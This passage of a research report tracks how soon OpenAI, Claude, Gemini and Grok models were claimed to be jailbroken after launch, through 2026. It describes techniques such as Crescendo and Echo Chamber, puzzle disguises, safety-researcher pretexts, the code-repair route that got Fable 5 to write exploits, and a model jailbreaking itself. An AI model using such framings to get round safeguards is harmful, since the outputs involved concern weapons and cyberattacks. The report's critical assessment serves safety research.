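| Basic | GPT-4o | 81 | 52 | 95 | 72 |
| Hardened | GPT-5 | 55 | 55 | 52 | 67 |
| Hardened | GPT-4o | 97 | 94 | 98 | 99 |

GPT-4o, by then more than a year old, scored better overall than GPT-5 in every configuration. Security Boulevard converted the overall scores into failure rates, which without a system prompt were 89% for GPT-5 and 71% for GPT-4o. These are not jailbreak rates, because the overall score also includes business alignment. A score near zero in that category is unsurprising for a model with no system prompt, since it has no assigned job to stick to, but it still lowers the total. The overall score is also not a simple average of the categories, and SPLX doesn't explain how it weighted them.

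Some individual scores are strange. GPT-4o's security score fell from 82 to 52 when it was given basic safety instructions, which should have helped. The system prompt may have given attackers something to steal, but if so, GPT-5 should have scored well without one, and it scored 2. The hardened prompt raised GPT-5's security score but lowered its safety score. Because the results are so erratic, the most useful comparison is probably the safety scores under the basic prompt, 57 against 95, which measure harmful content in something like a normal setup.

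Even SPLX's basic-prompt setup may not match ChatGPT. SPLX describes the prompt in one place as OpenAI's and in another as a minimal, generic set of instructions. The test is more relevant to developers, who can choose any system prompt or none when they build an app on GPT-5, than to ChatGPT users, who get OpenAI's instructions and any other safeguards around the product.

SPLX's sample jailbreak disguised a forbidden question as a decoding puzzle. According to SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*, the question was how to build a bomb, and GPT-5 responded with a cheerful promise to explain. The quoted part of the reply ends there, so it shows that the model didn't refuse, but not that it gave working instructions. SPLX had found similar weaknesses in Grok 4 and two Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, so this technique too was ready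 before GPT-5 came out.

OpenAI's own system card, by contrast, shows GPT-5 performing about as well as o3 and GPT-4o on StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreak tests, according to SC Media. Both findings could be true, because a model can resist a fixed set of known prompts and do worse against other attacks, especially those that unfold over several messages. CyberScoop also reported a step backwards five days after the launch, saying that many of the weaknesses outsiders found in GPT-5 had already been discovered and patched in older models. In 2023, Albert had instead found that a new model blocked most of the old prompts. Old weaknesses may have returned in GPT-5 because safe completions replaced some of the training that had fixed them, although none of the three companies tested this.

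A model can be jailbroken within a day despite the 5,000 hours of red-teaming, because many more people try to trick it once it launches. One person working full-time would take about two and a half years to do 5,000 hours, but 10,000 people would do as much on the first day if each spent half an hour. The 10,000 is an invented number, but it is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Users also bring more varied ideas than a hired team. Red-teamers with limited time should spend more of it on biological weapons than on petrol bombs, since a failure on biological weapons would do far more harm.

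All three companies sell protection against the problem they reported. NeuralTrust offers red-teaming and a filter that sits between users and a model. SPLX sells red-teaming, prompt hardening and real-time guardrails, and its post ends by offering a free scan. Tenable's ends by recommending its own product for controlling how employees use AI. Even so, NeuralTrust and Tenable got the same kind of answer in separate tests with related methods, which is stronger evidence than either test alone, though neither company reran the other's conversation. In the comment SC Media published, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was continually improving its defences against jailbreaks and did not dispute the findings.

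### The 2026 launches

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in its own products on 23 April 2026 and opened it to outside developers a day later, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 partners had already tried the model and that red-teamers had concentrated on biology and cybersecurity. Searches found no dated public jailbreak claim from the launch period.

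Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI offered $25,000 to anyone who could get GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions in the desktop version of Codex, its coding product. Applications opened on launch day and closed on 22 June. OpenAI's payments for such jailbreaks come with a non-disclosure agreement, so anyone who tried for the money instead of posting on X would not appear in a public count.

GPT-5.6 reached the general public on 9 July, after its limited preview. Again, no dated public claim of a jailbreak has been found. During the preview, Mowshowitz judged in *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the system card, that a sufficiently motivated person could still manage a jailbreak. He also noted that Sol without its classifiers was about as resistant to jailbreaks as GPT-5.5. If so, any real improvement in the launched product came from the safeguards around the model. UK AISI had bypassed those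 safeguards before launch, but Penligent, a security vendor, points out that the published evidence doesn't show that an ordinary ChatGPT user could repeat the attacks.

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Selected organisations got it on 3 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying users would follow in the coming days, so the count for the general public starts slightly later. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A cyber jailbreak of Astra could give an attacker much more than the hacking instructions that Albert got from GPT-4.

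Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in resisting jailbreaks also held over longer tasks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Part of the testing involved replaying jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked. This addresses the problem CyberScoop reported with GPT-5, where old weaknesses came back in a new model, but it can't show how Astra handles techniques nobody has thought of yet. Several searches found no dated public claim of a jailbreak of Astra.

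OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch because the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI acknowledged that its resistance to jailbreaks had slipped in some respects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after seeing the regressions, the company changed how readily both new models refuse high-risk requests, and that this only partly made up for them.

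SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found one such weakness before launch. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of the model rarely refused a set of requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when OpenAI's separate biology classifiers were switched off. GPT-6 Astra had refused more often in the same situation. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. The version that OpenAI supplied in response to the findings refused every request.

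The versions with full production safeguards refused throughout, so the whole product was never jailbroken. But if OpenAI had launched the early version, an attacker making this kind of request would have needed to bypass only the classifiers. The problem was fixed by the time SecureBio published its account on 2 December, fifteen days after the launch.

Some other alarming results for these models don't involve jailbreaks. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured how well the models could break into a realistic company network. The testers ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so no one had to trick them into attacking it.

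### From petrol bombs to pathogens

The table gives the earliest claim with a usable date for each model. The grades in brackets reflect only what the claimant showed, assuming the output was real.

| Model | Public launch | First dated claim | Claimant | Output claimed | Reproduced by others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Within about a day | Adversa AI | Phishing emails, hateful text (narrow or broader) | No report found |
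| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Same day, after about 4 hours | Pliny | Nuclear, drug and medical information (unclear) | No report found, though the method was public |
| o1 and o3 | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview); 16 April 2025 (o3) | Not established | | | |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Early February 2025 | Shimony | Help with attacking a Windows component (narrow at most) | No report found |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | Same day | Pliny | Drugs, a petrol bomb, a nerve agent, malware (possibly universal) | No report found |
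| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8 August 2025 | NeuralTrust and SPLX | Molotov instructions; an apparent answer about a bomb (minor) | Tenable got a Molotov recipe with a related method |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | None found | | | |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | None found | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Days after 3 September 2026 | None found | | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | None found | | | |

Several of the early claims involve weapons or hacking, the areas that OpenAI now guards most heavily. These claimed jailbreaks happened when the defences were weaker or, in the case of gpt-oss, when the model had no external safeguards. None of the claims includes an expert's assessment of whether the answers would have helped an attacker. The GPT-5 claims are the best documented and involve the mildest output. For the 2026 models, the known jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity were by invited testers,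 and there is no dated public claim that an outsider succeeded in either field after launch.

The absence of even minor jailbreak claims suggests that much of the record is missing, rather than that OpenAI's models became too hard for the public to jailbreak. OpenAI built its strongest classifiers to stop help with pathogens and cyberattacks, not with things like petrol bomb recipes. If outsiders had lost access to only the most dangerous answers, there should still be reports of minor jailbreaks like those of August 2025.

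Some of it may sit in posts on X or Discord that search engines index poorly. News sites may also have lost interest, since a fourth or fifth launch-day jailbreak is much less newsworthy than the first. Even people who built their reputation on publishing jailbreaks have become more selective. Pliny, for example, withheld a technique in July 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra had also been public for less than three weeks by early December, so a claim to have jailbroken it may not have surfaced yet.

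## First jailbreaks after Claude, Gemini and Grok launches

Outsiders also claimed to have jailbroken several Claude, Gemini and Grok models within hours or days of launch. As with OpenAI's models, the only evidence for most of these claims is the finder's own account. There is stronger evidence that some developers' models are easier to jailbreak than others. In July 2026, one team ran the same attacks on four companies' models and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Google's and xAI's models but none for Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

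### Claude Opus 4 and a stricter standard

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter protections than any earlier Claude model had. These included classifiers on prompts and outputs, like those Anthropic had tested in a public challenge earlier that year. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You* (2025), Pliny jailbroke the model on the first day, "at least for the basic stuff".

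That result doesn't show that the new protections failed. Anthropic had said they were meant to stop long, multi-step help with weapons, not access to a single, commonly available fact such as the chemical formula for sarin (a nerve agent). At first they covered only biological weapons, according to a statement by Anthropic quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Claude 4 You*.

More seriously, FAR.AI, the non-profit run by Adam Gleave, found a universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. Gleave said that a simple, repeatable trick in the first message got past the input classifier, which then flagged none of the later questions. The output classifier was triggered only occasionally, and the testers could usually get round it by rephrasing. Six hours is how long the testers worked, so it doesn't show how many days after launch the jailbreak became public.

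Claude Opus 4.5 launched on 24 November 2025, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who had used a preview. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* links to a Pliny jailbreak from around the launch. There is no sign that anyone else checked the jailbreak.

### Opus 4.6 in thirty minutes, or five days

AIM Intelligence, a company in Seoul that tests AI systems for weaknesses, announced in February 2026 that it had jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable public model. The announcement, in CIO Influence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*, says the company did this "in just 30 minutes following its release on February 6". This could mean that the jailbreak came half an hour after the launch, or that it took half an hour of work at some later point.

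Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* reports that AIM's researchers spent 30 minutes attacking the model and that the company announced the result five days after the launch. Only the five days count towards the time to first public jailbreak. Intelligibberish says the testing started immediately after the release, so AIM may have had its jailbreak on the first day and spent the remaining time writing it up.

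The launch date is also off by a day. AFP's report, carried by SpaceDaily, is dated 5 February, and *Claude Opus 4.6* (Jessie, 2026), a vendor's blog post, gives the same date. The time difference is the most likely explanation, because anything released after 7 a.m. in California on the 5th comes out on the 6th in Seoul. A one-day difference matters little here, but it would double the interval for a jailbreak published the day after launch.

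The first claim of an Opus 4.6 jailbreak came the day after launch, when BeeVoip, a personal blog, said its author had jailbroken the model. The proof offered was a letter the model had written to Anthropic, with the sensitive technical details removed. The letter is poor evidence that the model would help with anything dangerous.

AIM makes a far more alarming claim, that it got step-by-step instructions for making sarin and for producing smallpox and anthrax. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, so its classifiers should have been screening for biological requests like the smallpox and anthrax ones. If those answers were detailed and correct, AIM got past both the classifiers and the model's own refusals. The announcement doesn't establish that they were, because it includes no prompts, success rate or assessment by an outside biologist.

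Anthropic reported in its system card that the model refused only 14% of requests related to AI safety research, down from about 60% for its predecessor. According to AIM, this opened a nearly universal way to jailbreak the model. An attacker could plausibly do so by posing as a safety researcher, but AIM's announcement doesn't describe any test of this, such as sending the same requests with and without the research story. AIM also doesn't explain how the answers got past the classifiers, which wouldn't become more lenient just because the model did.

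AIM's thirty-minute jailbreak is also less surprising because the firm develops attacks professionally. A 2025 Newsfile announcement describes an AIM paper on compressing an attack that normally takes several messages into a single prompt, which was accepted by a leading language technology conference. The thirty minutes don't include the time AIM had already spent on such methods. Like the companies that attacked GPT-5, AIM sells services to fix the problem it reported. Intelligibberish found no public response from Anthropic.

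### From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. According to *OPUS‑4.7 Self‑Jailbreak*, a repost by Black & White Path, the model jailbroke itself while running as an agent inside software linked to Pliny. It reportedly wrote a universal jailbreak, tried it on the live Claude website and succeeded in five of six categories of attack, all in under twenty minutes. If this is true, jailbreakers could have a model do much of the work of jailbreaking itself. The account is second-hand, and without a date for the original claim, the time from launch to jailbreak is unknown.

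Opus 4.8 came out in the last week of May, according to Anthropic's *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026*. The earliest dated finding against it comes from the automated campaign by the Italian institute AI4I, described earlier. Franco (2026), who heads the institute's AI security lab, concluded that sustained automated attacks could still reliably break both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. This is better evidence than a screenshot, but a campaign of that size has little in common with a hobbyist's launch-day post, and its date mostly reflects when the researchers finished their work.

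Pliny's claim against Fable 5 came on 10 June, the day after the launch, by the account of HEAL Security, and Anthropic disputes it.

### Gemini, from election stories to smallpox

Google introduced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google vs OpenAI vs AI Alliance*. The earliest jailbreak with a usable date came from the security company HiddenLayer about three months later, in March 2024. Its researchers got the model to produce election misinformation, which counts as a jailbreak because Google had taken special care to prevent it. They also extracted the model's hidden instructions by swapping in synonyms, though that isn't a jailbreak under the definitions used here. Three months is long compared with other cases in this record, and hobbyists had probably succeeded sooner without leaving an easily found report.

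There is little evidence of how soon Gemini 2.5 Pro was first jailbroken. *Gemini's New Version Tops Arena Leaderboard, But Is Jailbroken Shortly After Release* refers to a jailbreak soon after an update on 5 June 2025. The model had been available since March, so even if the account is right, it doesn't show how soon the original version was jailbroken.

Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, is the best-known case. Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025), citing the Korean newspaper Maeil Business, reports that AIM Intelligence jailbroke the model in only five minutes. When the company's testers asked for instructions for making the smallpox virus, the model gave detailed steps that they called viable. The testers then had it make a harmless slide deck mocking its own failure, and later used its coding tools to build a website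 with instructions for sarin and homemade explosives.

The Android Authority article is dated 1 December, thirteen days after the launch. As with Opus 4.6, the headline figure of five minutes measures how long AIM spent attacking the model, so it doesn't show how long the defences lasted after launch.

Gizbot points out that AIM published neither its prompts nor its full results, so nobody outside the company could check whether the smallpox steps were viable. Android Authority asked Google for comment but had not received a reply when it published.

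At least one person complained publicly before AIM did. By 27 November, a user had posted *Gemini 3 Pro produced detailed hazardous-chemistry “safety curriculum” in Turkish* on Google's developer forum. The model presented dangerous chemistry as advice on preventing accidents, in enough detail that the user thought a malicious reader could misuse it. The user had reported this to Google's programme for security flaws, which closed the case as "working as intended / hallucination". The user accepted that the programme covers problems such as stolen data and hijacked accounts, but someone who reports a jailbreak through the wrong channel may get no fix and no confirmation.

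It is hard to say whether that conversation was a jailbreak, and the same problem affects other Gemini 3 Pro results. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without a jailbreak, while GPT and Claude models complied with almost none on extreme topics. A model that answers a plain request doesn't need to be jailbroken, so a record that counts only jailbreaks can make a permissive model look better than it is.

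### Grok 4 and two published techniques

xAI released Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Grok 4*). NeuralTrust, which also jailbroke GPT-5 a month later, reported jailbreaking Grok 4 two days after its release, on 11 July.

NeuralTrust's researchers jailbroke Grok-4 by combining Crescendo and Echo Chamber, two techniques that were already public and that testers would soon use on GPT-5. Microsoft described Crescendo in an April 2024 paper. Echo Chamber, NeuralTrust's own technique, became public on 23 June 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*. The researchers started with Echo Chamber and switched to Crescendo when progress stalled, which often succeeded within two more exchanges, according to TechTalks' *Jailbreaking Grok-4* (2025).

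*Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) describes the test design in more detail. The team tested by hand through xAI's developer interface, started new sessions to keep the conversations separate, and counted a success only when Grok 4 gave step-by-step harmful instructions. The three targets came from the original Crescendo paper.

| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Molotov cocktail | 67% |
| Methamphetamine | 50% |
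| A toxin | 30% |

The model flagged the conversation when early attempts steered it too openly, so the researchers had to start more gently. But in one Molotov cocktail test, it gave the instructions before they had used Crescendo.

NeuralTrust doesn't say how many attempts its percentages are based on. A 67% success rate could mean two successes in three attempts or 67 in a hundred, and the second would be much more reliable. Attempts at the most dangerous target succeeded least often, as expected. The article's other details also need some care, since its comparison with GPT-4o dates that model's launch to March 2024, two months too early.

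The test also used no system prompt, so the result applies less to the Grok app than to apps built on the bare model. The same approach still got three kinds of prohibited answer, so it is broader than NeuralTrust's single success against GPT-5, which was about Molotov cocktails. Whether it counts as a universal jailbreak depends on how reliable a universal jailbreak has to be.

xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports its safety tests, so outsiders couldn't compare NeuralTrust's results with xAI's own. Willison complained about the missing card at the time. xAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the jailbreak.

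### Grok 4.5 within hours

Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Grok 4.5 within hours of its release on 8 July 2026. Screenshots appeared to show the model helping to make illegal drugs and explosives, extract toxins and write malicious software. Pliny said the method combined framing requests as academic or security-related with gradually steering the model.

Penligent's *Grok 4.5 Jailbreak Exposes the Limits of AI Safety Guardrails*, an unusually careful post for a security vendor's blog, notes that the screenshots of the jailbreak omit the system prompt, the exact model version and the product Pliny used. The product matters because Cursor, which makes coding software and helped train the model, offered Grok 4.5 in its own products with added safeguards, so a jailbreak that worked in one product might have failed in another.

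Penligent found no full analysis of the incident from SpaceXAI by 11 July, and the company's safety page had no model card for Grok 4.5. Three days is a short time to produce one, but the previous October xAI had sent only an automated reply to a private report of a universal jailbreak.

On 14 July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that a prompt the security company Mindgard had used to jailbreak ChatGPT's image generator also worked on Grok. The prompt contained no explicit request for sexual or violent pictures, but Grok produced them with little or no further instruction. Axios reviewed the prompt, so this claim received some outside scrutiny, unlike Pliny's.

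### The dated claims

The table lists the earliest jailbreak claim found for each model, plus a later claim where that one is better known. Models marked "Not established" may have been jailbroken, but their first claim has no reliable date.

| Model | Public launch | First dated claim | Claimant | Output claimed | Reproduced by others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 to 3.7 | March 2024 to February 2025 | Not established | | | |
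| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Same day | Pliny | "Basic" forbidden answers | No report found; FAR.AI found a separate universal jailbreak |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Around launch | Pliny | Unclear | No report found |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 6 February 2026; AIM five days after launch | BeeVoip; AIM Intelligence | A text to Anthropic; sarin, smallpox and anthrax instructions | No report found |
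| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Not established | Linked to Pliny | Five of six attack categories | No report found |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Week of 25 May 2026 | June 2026 | Franco | Answers across ten harm categories tested | Judge models confirmed the saved answers |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | Pliny | Exploit and drug information | Anthropic disputes it |
| Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | Second half of 2026 | Not established | | | |
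| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | March 2024 | HiddenLayer | Election misinformation | No report found |
| Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 | 2024 | Not established | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | June 2025, after an update | Unclear | Unclear | No report found |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | By 27 November 2025; AIM by 1 December | A forum user; AIM Intelligence | Hazardous chemistry; smallpox, sarin and explosives instructions | No report found |
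| Gemini 4 | 2026 | Not established | | | |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Not established | | | |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 11 July 2025 | NeuralTrust | Petrol bomb, drug and toxin instructions | No report found |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Within hours | Pliny | Drugs, explosives, toxins, malware | Not this method; FAR.AI found many others |

Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Claude Opus 4 on its first day and Fable 5 on its second, while the first jailbreak of Grok 4 came two days after launch. Claude did no better than Grok by these dates alone, but they don't show how much work each jailbreak took or how widely it applied.

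### Who fell to old techniques

In 2025 the same jailbreak often worked on models from several companies. CERT/CC, the US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, described two that worked on Claude, Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT and several other products. The Echo Chamber jailbreak had worked on small Gemini and GPT models before NeuralTrust tried it on Grok 4. *Security of AI* summarises NeuralTrust's own tests, in which Echo Chamber succeeded more than 90% of the time in half of the harm categories and more than 40% of the time in the rest.

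By July 2026, the companies differed more in how well their models resisted jailbreaks. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI ran the same attacks on flagship models from four developers. The team broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and text encodings. Most came from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The team adapted them rather than copying them because developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely.

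Software then assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and experts assembled another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it got help with more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. None of NeuralTrust's three success rates against Grok 4 would have passed that threshold, though the two tests used different requests.

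| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About one in sixteen random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, as did more than three in four of the expert ones. FAR.AI didn't test Pliny's method, but someone with Pliny's experience could easily have found a jailbreak within hours, which makes the launch-day claim much more believable. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded no universal jailbreaks, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually strong Claude or GPT model.

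FAR.AI's zeros for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are compatible with Franco's finding that both could be broken, because Franco counted successes on individual requests, while FAR.AI looked for techniques that worked reliably across a field. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which are often stronger. Those attacks, or an unpublished technique, might still break either model. Fixed combinations of old techniques were enough for Grok and Gemini, but not for Claude or GPT.

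Grok was weakest in cybersecurity, where finding a universal jailbreak cost an estimated $24. It had improved in biology, where expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. Its defenses in the other four fields stayed as weak or got weaker. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that $58 bought an attack that extracted harmful information in every field tested. Given the biology result, this doesn't mean that the attack was a universal jailbreak in every field.

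Claude's pattern differs because Anthropic put its strongest protection around a few subjects. Except for FAR.AI's, the early jailbreak claims against Opus 4 involved other subjects. The main later exception is AIM's unverified smallpox claim against Opus 4.6.

Gemini is particularly vulnerable in long conversations. Cisco tested 15 models and found that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18% of the time with a single message and 73% of the time with several. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 3% and 25%. Setting Grok 4.1 Fast to reason before answering lowered the success rate of multi-message attacks by about 45 percentage points. A jailbreak claim that leaves out the settings may therefore describe a version of the model that is much easier to jailbreak than the one most people use.

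FAR.AI privately sent full transcripts to the affected companies. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. The leaderboard does count jailbreaks without rating how much each would help an attacker, but the requests all concerned weapons or cyberattacks, and the same limitation applied to all four companies. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment in safeguards. SpaceXAI didn't respond to a reporter's request for comment.

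## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreaks and suspension of June 2026

The US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic calls minor, in the month before FAR.AI tested the model and found no universal jailbreak. Two separate jailbreak claims emerged in the model's first week. Pliny posted one on X, and Anthropic denies that it was a jailbreak. Amazon researchers described the other in a private report, which led to the suspension.

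| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 10 June | Pliny claims to have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials about his researchers' finding |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
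| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

In its launch post, Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks.

### Pliny's claim

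Pliny said that a method using several AI agents had got Fable 5 to give useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence was a set of screenshots. Pliny also posted the model's supposed system prompt, which this report doesn't count as a jailbreak.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of Pliny's examples had not come from Fable 5. The obvious explanation is that they came from Opus 4.8, the fallback model, though Anthropic didn't identify the model in its published reply.

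According to Anthropic, the examples that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information that was already public. The company said Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it declined, a technique that works on nearly all language models. This doesn't disable the separate classifiers. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to get dangerous material.

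Anthropic counted a jailbreak as real only if it bypassed the core safeguards and gave meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Many of the launch-week claims against other companies' models would also fail that test. This report uses a broader definition, which counts a forbidden answer about explosives as a minor jailbreak even if the same information is in any library, so Pliny may well have achieved one. No outsider has confirmed either Anthropic's or Pliny's account of which model wrote which answers.

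Some old techniques also still worked on Fable 5. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, runs its whole catalogue of known techniques against each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing short, so 0DIN treats 11 as a minimum.

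Hall doesn't describe what the 11 techniques unlocked, so they could all be minor. The large drop from 130 probably overstates the improvement against new attacks, because every technique in the catalogue had worked on an earlier model and Anthropic had time to defend against many of them before Fable 5 came out. Hall also blames the shutdown on Pliny's post, while Anthropic, officials and reporters all trace it to Amazon.

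### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first companies to get access to Mythos. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in launch week. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and has given the most detailed outside description of it.

According to Moussouris in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked the models to repair the code instead, Fable 5 cooperated. It took the researchers several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

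A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so Fable 5 answered the harmless-sounding request with much of what it had just refused to give. A script that tests a repair can also be close to an attack, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack. In one case, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's tests of other models then showed that an attacker didn't need Fable 5 to get these particular results. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic also tried the exploit demonstration on eight models, and all of them could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

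However, the flaws in Amazon's report were already known or planted, and Anthropic describes them as relatively simple. A weak model can match a strong one on easy problems, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same technique would unlock Fable 5's ability to find flaws in harder code that other models miss. Anthropic most wants to keep that ability from attackers, and it says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities. A test on difficult, previously unknown flaws would be much better evidence for or against this claim.

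Most of the finding was minor by Anthropic's own rules, which count fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and the company's classifiers aren't meant to block such fixes. The exploit demonstration is harder to grade because Anthropic does try to block all exploit writing, but Haiku 4.5 was capable of producing this exploit. Anthropic classed the whole finding as minor. Moussouris went further and said that asking a model to fix bugs and test the fixes isn't a bypass of anything.

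### From a phone call to a shutdown

Accounts differ on whether Amazon told Anthropic or the government first. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, and ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* also reports that Amazon went to Anthropic first. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reports that Amazon took the finding to the Commerce Department rather than to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan's version is somewhat more convincing because they spoke to more than half a dozen people involved, but they don't say when Amazon notified Anthropic.

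The government learned of the finding on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-driven cyberattacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' models too.

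At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether the companies had found anything themselves. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that they had, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

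Officials say they spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national-security threat without explaining it.

The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, because US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person lives in the United States. Anthropic cut off all users that evening. Willison, whose script sent the model a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

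### Whether a narrow jailbreak justified a recall

The order gave no specific details of the security concern, so the government's case has to be inferred from officials' comments. Mythos can find unknown flaws in software and chain them into complete attacks without human help. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could give the public the same abilities, which Anthropic considers too dangerous to release. An official told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

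That reasoning is sound if the jailbreak reached those abilities. Fox Business reports that it unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, but Anthropic and Moussouris both contradict this, and officials haven't published evidence that it did. The government also reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group was already using the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear and that, according to Anthropic, the White House never raised Chinese access with the company.

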